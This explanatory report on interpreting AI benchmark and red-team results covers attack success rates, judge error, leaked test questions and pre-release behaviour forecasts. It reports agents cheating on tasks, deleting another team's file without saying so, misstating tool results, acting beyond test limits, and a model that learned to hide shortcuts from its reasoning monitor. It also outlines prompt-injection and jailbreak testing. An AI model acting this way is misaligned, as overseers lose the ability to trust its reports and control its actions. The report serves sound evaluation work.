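Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems who has called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", is more hopeful. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the usual complaints, including that developers game benchmarks and that results don't carry over to the real world. Hardt accepts these complaints but thinks they miss why benchmarks have driven so much progress. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks benchmarks are broken but can be fixed.

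Hardt's main evidence comes from image recognition. He summarises it in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that he wrote ahead of the book. A model's accuracy on one set of pictures is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models stays largely the same. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, the ranking did not change. He concludes that benchmarks mainly produce rankings and that one should not take the scores themselves too seriously.

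That did not hold for safety when Desai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared rankings rather than raw scores. The rankings disagreed, which matters to a buyer choosing between two products because the choice depends only on which is better. The two sets of findings are compatible because ImageNet and ImageNot set the same kind of task with different pictures, while two refusal benchmarks may differ in what counts as harmful, how the questions are put and who grades the answers. Hardt's argument gives some support to relying on capability rankings, which Desai and colleagues also found to agree fairly consistently.

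Hardt himself thinks language models have weakened the case. A worse model may rank higher because it was trained on more questions similar to those in the test, and nobody outside the developer knows what the training data contained. He proposes training every model briefly on the same examples of the task before testing it. An agency could do this with models whose weights it can download, but it would need the developer's cooperation for a commercial service. The extra training might also change the behaviour the agency wants to measure.

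He also points out that rankings become unstable when they combine many different tasks. Suppose an agency ranks products on three tests and averages the ranks. Product A comes first on two tests and second on the third, and Product B comes second on the first two and first on the third, so A wins with an average of 1.33 against 1.67. The agency then adds two weaker products, which finish behind both A and B on the first two tests but between them on the third, pushing A down to fourth. A's average rises to 2.00 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now wins, although neither product has changed. An officer who looks at each test separately avoids this problem but has to decide which test matters most.

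## Reading red-team results

Sellers often report red-team results as percentages, next to the benchmark scores. Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, which takes only one documented example, or estimate how often the failure happens, which takes much more evidence. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the first use an "existence proof" and do not object to it. They criticise how people compare attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour under a stated procedure and judge.

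Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user-reported incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents. If even a few of the reports are accurate, such failures can happen, but the list gives no rate because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, could estimate a rate because the study started from 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them.

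### What a rate has to specify

An attack success rate estimates a probability, and Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to specify which one. The tester has to define a population of attempts (who asks for what), an effort budget (how many tries, with what skill and tools) and a rule for what counts as a failure, which a judge applies. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the system stays the same.

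The population often gets the least attention. One earlier study used 160 "harmful" requests to try to get models to break their providers' usage policies, and reported success rates above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category, they found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. The high success rate is therefore weak evidence that the models often broke the policy.

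A red-team success rate depends on the attackers' skill and persistence. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on December 1, 2026. The tracker includes contests in which anyone can try to break anonymous models. In one contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 participants succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. A group of only experts or only beginners would have produced a different rate. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated per message or per conversation. An attacker who needs ten messages in one conversation to achieve a break has a rate of 10% per message and 100% per conversation.

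### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred. Two sellers could therefore correctly report success rates of 1% and 63% for the same system, if one reports the rate per attempt and the other reports the rate over a hundred attempts.

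Chouldechova and colleagues found this confusion in a well-known comparison of two attack methods on a Llama 2 model. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, so the first was reported as more effective. But the first method generated 392 replies to each request and had the most promising one judged, while the second had a single reply judged. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain requests 50 times at a higher randomness setting, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialised methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

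A buyer cannot always convert between the success rate for one attempt and the rate for k attempts, because the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes the same p for every request. For example, testers might send the same 100 forbidden requests to two systems. The first has a 1% chance of complying each time it receives a request. The second always complies with one of the requests and never with the other 99. Both average 1% on a single attempt, but after 100 attempts at each request, the first will have complied with about 63 requests and the second with only one. A determined attacker would therefore get much more out of the first system, and the single-attempt average would not reveal this difference.

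Readers can easily lose track of how many attempts a red-team score covers, as Gray Swan's results on indirect prompt injection show. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) presents the first figure as the share of attempts that succeeded, which would mean that about 14 of the 15 attacks worked. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, 94.3% would correspond to a success rate of only about 17% per attack. A contracting officer could make the opposite mistake with a rival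 product advertised as having a 2.3% success rate per attack. It would look as safe as Argon, but under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds would be 29%.

### When testers find nothing

A seller may report that testers made 1,000 attempts and none succeeded, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. For 1,000 attempts, the bound is 3 in 1,000. If an agency's public assistant receives 10,000 similar attempts a month, up to 30 could therefore succeed, consistent with the seller's report. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the seller would need 30,000 attempts with no successes.

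The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the attempts the agency expects. Sending 20 requests 50 times each does not give 1,000 independent trials, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. The bound also requires the judge to notice every failure. If the judge misses 30% of failures, the bound rises from 3 in 1,000 to about 4.3 in 1,000.

### How the judge shifts a low rate

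Judges also flag some safe replies as failures, and these false alarms inflate the reported failure rate most when real failures are rare. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts on System A, and 100 of the replies are real failures, a true rate of 1%. The judge catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 safe replies. It therefore flags 90 + 198 = 288 replies, so the reported rate is 2.9%. More than two thirds of the reported failures are false alarms.

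Now suppose that System B fails twice as often, at 2%, but writes in a plainer style, so the judge wrongly flags only 1% of its safe replies. It flags 180 + 98 = 278, a rate of 2.8%. System B looks slightly safer than System A, although the same judge graded both. Chouldechova and colleagues write the relationship as

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. In principle a tester can solve this for α. At low rates the answer is very sensitive to FPR, however. If the tester believes that the judge's false-alarm rate on System A is 1% when it is really 2%, the corrected estimate is 2.1%, about double the truth. It is safer to have people read all 288 flagged replies, which removes the false alarms and leaves 90 real failures, a slight underestimate.

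Changing the judge has reversed the ranking of two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. They recommend that testers report the judge's accuracy separately for each system. An officer can ask for those figures, or for a sample of graded replies from each product.

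### What Gray Swan's cheating rates support

Gray Swan's most publicised test counts how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Each of 20 models went through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan averages the share of runs with cheating over the 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

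| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The table is strong evidence about the tested scenarios. Randomness between runs is very unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Smaller gaps are less certain because the intervals can be wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). The averages also don't show where the cheating occurred. Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, and the 20% would matter more to a buyer whose work resembles that scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so buyers can check the ones closest to their own work.

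It is harder to draw conclusions about cheating in general, because these 25 scenarios have to stand for every task an agent might receive. More runs of the same scenarios would not help much. If testers run k scenarios m times each, the variance of the average is

B/k + W/(km)

Here B is the variance in cheating rates between scenarios, and W is the average variance between runs of one scenario. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose a model's cheating rate averages 10% across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then B is 0.04, W is 0.05, and the standard errors are as follows.

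| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 4.5 points |
| 25 | 500 | 12,500 | 4.0 points |
| 125 | 1 | 125 | 2.7 points |
| 250 | 5 | 1,250 | 1.4 points |

Running the same 25 scenarios a hundred times as often barely improves the estimate, whereas spreading the original 125 runs over 125 scenarios cuts the error by 40%. The bound for clean trials also applies to scenarios, so a model that never cheated in any of the 25 could still cheat in as many as 11% of scenarios of this kind.

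Even these calculations are generous, because they treat the scenarios as a random sample. People wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them from a list of all possible tasks. Scenarios that share an environment also probably resemble one another, so these 25 may provide less information than 25 independent ones would. Anthropic said in a 2025 statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". It has also warned that differences in failure rates between models in its own audits may partly reflect which version of a set-up its testers happened to find.

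Other tests confirm that cheating depends heavily on the circumstances. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that on cybersecurity tasks run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the rate of attempted cheating was 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. (Both models are older than the leaders in Gray Swan's table.) Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that stern instructions against cheating lowered the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, found that agents that rarely cheat alone did so in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An agency that plans to run agents in teams should not rely on a rate measured for agents working alone.

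The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the results to higher-stakes settings. This has some support, since Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But that is evidence about the effects of training, and a buyer cannot use it to predict how much worse a model with a rate of 14% will behave in high-stakes work than one with a rate of 4%.

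The cheating rate is an even weaker measure of honesty, because an agent can take a forbidden shortcut and admit it, or follow every rule and then misstate what it found. AISI tested candour separately by asking models what they had done. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some models may have misunderstood the rules, in which case their answers would be mistaken rather than dishonest. Gray Swan has separate benchmarks for sycophancy and manipulative design, and its cheating rate should not be used in place of either.

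### What a single failure proves

Red-teamers can fairly reply to this arithmetic that they often look for failures without trying to estimate a rate. If a seller claims that no user can get its assistant to reveal personal records, one transcript of a user doing so refutes the claim, even if the testers chose their attacks by instinct, kept no count of their attempts and tried only one scenario. Judge error also matters less, because a person can read the transcript and check the records.

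In July 2026, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet during 122 evaluation attempts on two cybersecurity challenges, according to its account quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). Because the attempts covered only two challenges, 19 divided by 122 is a poor estimate of how often agents do this elsewhere. The incidents do disprove any claim that these agents always stay within the limits of a test. The models ran with their safety filters off, so a seller could still defend a narrower claim about its filtered product.

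How much a failure should worry a buyer depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in use and whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit. Anthropic asks both questions about its own audits. An agency can answer the first by comparing the transcript with its own prompts, tools and users. If the set-up is realistic and the possible harm is severe, one failure may be enough reason to refuse the system or require a fix, even if nobody knows how rare it is.

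A found failure is less useful for choosing between offers, because skilled testers nearly always find one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Of two models released six months apart, however, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. An officer comparing two offers can therefore ask how many hours equally skilled testers needed to find the first serious failure in each. If a seller reports no failures, the officer can ask how long the testers looked.

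## Weighing scores that sellers report or train towards

A seller usually chooses which results to publish, and a published score can rise while the trait it is meant to measure stays the same. A developer can test many versions of a model and report only the best result. Test questions can leak into the training data, so the model recalls answers instead of working them out. Or the developer can train against the behaviour the test measures, and the model may learn to hide it. None of this requires bad faith, and the model card may look the same in every case.

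### Publishing the best of many scores

Suppose a model would answer 84% of all possible honesty questions acceptably, and its developer runs ten tests of 200 different questions each. Each score has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, and the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, or about 88%. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will on average be about four points above the model's true rate.

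Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a request and vote for the better of two replies from unnamed models, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best rating. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories in the same months.

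To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. With a 38-point gap, the higher-rated model should win about 55% of contests between the two. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study because one of their own models seemed to appear in too few contests.

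The leaderboard's operators disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that it disappears as new votes come in. The operators also objected that the simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. This criticism is fair, and the paper gives two different sizes for the gain, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Their point that the identical copies had overlapping error margins is weaker, because the copies could differ only by chance, and a developer free to publish the higher rating benefits from that chance difference.

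New votes remove the luck from the score, but not the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's voters like best. The operators see this as a benefit, since they think a leaderboard should help developers find their best model. They are right if the buyer wants to know what those voters like, but a higher rating gained this way does not assure a buyer that the model is more truthful.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated on April 30, 2026, addresses part of the problem. Arena now marks the rating of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. A developer that wants a rating before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit private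 versions, for instance to three at a time, but developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. A reader therefore cannot tell how many other versions were rated without their scores being published.

### Leaked questions and faulty grading

Arena also shares conversations from private tests with the developers, who can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training examples from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test with similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training did little to improve performance on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. Even so, the experiment shows that training on similar material can raise one score without a comparable gain elsewhere.

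The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified had a more direct leak. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source software projects. A model has to repair the code, and automated tests check the repair. OpenAI introduced this version in August 2024 to fix errors in the original 2023 benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers then routinely reported their scores on it when they released new models.

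On February 23, 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required details that were missing from the task description. For example, one rejected correct repairs unless they named a function `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for extra features that weren't in the description.

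Those 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every fair problem and failed every flawed one would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to improve without passing flawed problems.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem from the identification number alone.

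Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the errors do not cancel out, because passing a test that requires a detail missing from the problem description depends more on having seen the answer than on skill. A model that has seen the original repair can supply a function name the description omits and pass, while an equally skilled model that has not seen it fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software in which the required detail appeared.

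The benchmark measured ability, but a test of honesty can leak into training data in the same way. If a model is trained on the published questions, it may give the approved answers to them but behave differently when a user raises the same issue in other words.

### Training a model to hide what it does

Developers routinely reward and penalise the behaviour that a safety test measures, which often improves it. But a penalty works only when the grader detects a problem. Suppose an agent in training gains 10 extra points by taking a forbidden shortcut and loses 30 if caught. If the monitor catches fewer than one shortcut in three, taking shortcuts raises the agent's average score. The agent can also raise its score by learning to avoid detection.

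*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that, under incentives of this kind, more training can make an agent better at evading its monitor. An agent might also learn to follow safety rules only when it recognises safety training, much as a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Baum's argument is theoretical, but Google has reported a case that fits it.

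Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers search this text for signs of cheating. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage.

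| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model probably cheated more at the end than at the start, but a buyer who saw only the first figure would have thought that it had become more honest, or at least cheated less. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it left 11 unmentioned. If shortcuts became 26% more common, as the solutions suggest, it would have taken 126 at the end and left 46 unmentioned. Hidden shortcuts would have about quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop would then mostly reflect a change in how much the model wrote about its shortcuts.

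In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the difference, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. If a seller offers clean reasoning as evidence of good behaviour, an officer should ask whether training ever penalised the reasoning. A count of shortcuts in the agent's actual work would be better evidence.

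### Integrity tests sold to employers

Employers have long had to judge similar evidence about people. They buy written integrity tests to screen applicants, often for jobs in shops, and the companies that sell the tests also conduct much of the research on them. Some tests include direct questions about attitudes to theft or past dishonesty, while others include questions about traits such as dependability.

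*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 correlations between integrity test scores and behaviour at work. The estimated correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance was 0.41. The technical report behind the article, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), gives more detailed results. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) analysed 104 studies that met professional standards for test validation and found much weaker relationships.

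| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or absenteeism | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| The same, as admitted by the person tested | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| The same, from other sources | 0.32 | 0.11 (other people's reports), 0.15 (employers' records) |

Both teams adjusted these figures for errors in measuring the outcome. Ones and colleagues also adjusted for the narrower range of scores among people already hired, but this explains little of the gap, because a similar adjustment raised Van Iddekinge and colleagues' estimate for job performance only from 0.15 to 0.18. They also reported correlations of 0.16 with performance in training and 0.09 with staff turnover.

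The result most relevant to a buyer of AI is that studies by test publishers found a correlation of 0.27 between test scores and job performance, while studies by others found 0.12. If scores and performance follow the usual bell curve, 59% of applicants in the top half on the test would also be in the top half for performance at a correlation of 0.27, compared with 54% at 0.12 and 50% by chance. The publishers may have studied different tests or jobs, so the gap does not prove that they selected favourable results. Ones and colleagues had found little difference between published and unpublished results, but that is a separate comparison, because a test publisher's study can appear in a journal.

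In both reviews, the tests predicted what people admitted far better than what others observed. This may be partly because employers miss most theft. But someone who is guarded on the test will probably be guarded about past thefts too, which makes the two answers agree. A seller who validates an honesty score against a model's own account of its behaviour risks the same problem.

The publishers defended their tests in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012), stressing that even the new review had linked integrity tests to counterproductive behaviour. They objected to how the review coded past studies, to its exclusion of several kinds of study, and to the implication that publishers produce biased research. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*,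 added that the review used an incomplete set of studies and counted some scales that were not integrity tests.

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (*The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, 2012) replied that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their standards, and that the critics' concerns would barely change the results. Sackett and Schmitt (*On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, 2012) then compared the most relevant studies, those that tested applicants and later measured their behaviour without relying on self-reports. They doubted that the exclusions or the statistical adjustments explained the disagreement. Nobody could find the cause, because neither team had documented every estimate it used.

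Critics also worried that applicants would fake their answers to get the job. If faking made the tests useless, scores should predict performance less well among applicants than among current employees. Ones and colleagues found the opposite, with correlations of 0.40 for applicants and 0.29 for employees. Scores predicted counterproductive behaviour less well among applicants (0.44) than among employees (0.54), but the studies also differed in timing and in how they measured the outcome. Harris and colleagues complained that the 2012 review had left out some of the evidence that the tests resist faking.

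So faking does not appear to make integrity tests worthless. This gives AI buyers only limited reassurance, because a job applicant usually takes such a test once, with little chance to practise, while a developer can run a safety test thousands of times during training and keep whatever changes raise the score.

### Checks a buyer can make, and what they cost

Testing on data that the vendor cannot access, as OMB advises, is the best protection against leaked questions, but writing new questions is expensive. SWE-bench Verified required about 5,100 expert reviews, or about ten for each problem that OpenAI kept, and many of those problems were still faulty. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, and concedes that this takes a lot of resources.

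An agency can start with a smaller check, comparing a model's scores on published and private questions. Suppose the model scores 70% on 200 published questions and 60% on 200 private ones. The standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so a ten-point gap is only just larger than chance would explain. The private questions may also be harder. If several other models each score the same on both sets, leakage becomes the more likely explanation. Outsiders cannot look for faults in private questions, however. The questions also reach the seller as soon as the agency sends them to a commercial service, so the contract has to forbid the seller from keeping them or training on them.

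Asking for full results costs the buyer much less. An officer can require each bidder to list every version it tested, every benchmark it ran and every score, with dates. The requirement has to apply to all bidders, or a candid seller will look worse than one that shows only its best results. The officer usually cannot verify that the list is complete, but can make the seller warrant in the contract that it is. Sellers may resist, or charge more for the extra work.

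An independent run stops the seller from choosing which score to show. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed new results because they came from the benchmark's maintainers rather than from the developers. Gray Swan also runs its own tests, on 17 benchmarks by Faisal's count. The cheating test alone takes at least 2,500 agent runs, and someone has to pay for the computing and check the grading. An independent tester can also repeat a bad test. The research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified itself, on 484 of the problems, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

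NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme in July 2026 to combine independent runs with unseen questions. Organisations submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. An agency that contributes data learns how leading models perform on its task without running the tests itself.

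Using the programme mainly takes effort and waiting time. The agency has to supply original data and a meaningful task, and NIST will accept only a very limited number of additions in the first phase. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, these tests use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they do not measure honesty. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that users should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks. An agency could propose a truthfulness test based on its own records, but NIST would have to select it, and developers could decline to take part.

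## Checking whether scores predict behaviour in use

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a later outcome that matters. Even when an independent laboratory tests a system on questions the developer has never seen, the score can be a poor predictor of what the system does once people rely on it. Employers can check the predictive validity of a hiring test by testing applicants, hiring some and tracking their performance at work. The equivalent for an AI system is to predict how often it will misbehave, release it, and count how often it does.

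A study of whether scores predict behaviour in use needs a countable outcome, such as the share of replies in which an assistant claims to have checked a source it never opened. Before seeing any results, the forecaster must fix the forecast, the period it covers and the counting rules. Otherwise it is easy to adjust the forecast or the definition of misbehaviour until they match the results. After release, the count must follow the same rules, because a stricter grader would raise the rate even if the system behaved exactly as expected. The forecaster must also compare the forecast with a simple baseline. Predicting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's is right fairly often, so a weather service is worth paying for only if it does better.

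### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI makes such forecasts by replaying recent ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model. After software has removed identifying details, the researchers randomly sample users' messages from these conversations. They delete everything after each sampled message, and the new model writes the next reply.

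An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Language models then count the known kinds, following fixed grading instructions for each category. The share of replies in each category is the forecast rate. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders over its real conversations and compare the resulting rates with the forecasts.

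This differs from OpenAI's usual safety test, Challenging Prompts, which is built from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.1 produced harassing content in response to 29.4% of the harassment prompts in that test, but in only about 0.07% of its replies to ChatGPT users. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.6 that such error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". A contracting officer who sees the 29.4% on a system card should not use it to predict how often the model will produce harassing content in use.

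The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they forecast rates for 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment and self-harm, and most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, all conversations with attached files, and the interface through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. An agency would probably buy one of the excluded services, so the rates describe a different group of users from its staff.

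### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 combinations of category and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some categories are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this roughly right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that copies the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

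Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is harder. Williams and colleagues looked at harmful-content categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next, which happened 13 times over three releases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model had produced anything unsafe and the test therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. Part of the simulation's advantage therefore comes from Challenging Prompts being saturated on extremism, though a buyer who relied on that test would have missed the same changes.

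### Where the forecasts failed

Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very good and others were badly wrong. The rates below are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
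| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast that this behaviour would fall more than sixfold, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

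Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 categories, but its average score under the statistical rule chosen in advance was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed, which favours the assumption of no change. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine.

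That defence would not help a buyer much, because nobody knows before release which rates will move. The simulation forecast that rates in eight categories would change at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's actual rates, but only five moved in the forecast direction. (The 92% comes from comparing two simulations, which cancels some shared errors.) A large forecast change is a reason to investigate, but on this record it is not reliable enough to decide a purchase.

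To find the cause of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. A perfect replay would have produced the same rates as real use, but the rates differed, and this mismatch explains most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that the simulation ran the model through different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed this. They estimate that the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect replay, but a new forecast with the repaired software would have to confirm that.

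Ideally, the team would not have changed its forecast after filing it. It filed one set of predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and replaced it on April 20, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not influence the forecast, but a buyer deciding in March would have had only the first version. That version did not clearly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The revised version did (p = 0.006), but its advantage became marginal (p = 0.047) after the team corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates. The team published all three sets of results.

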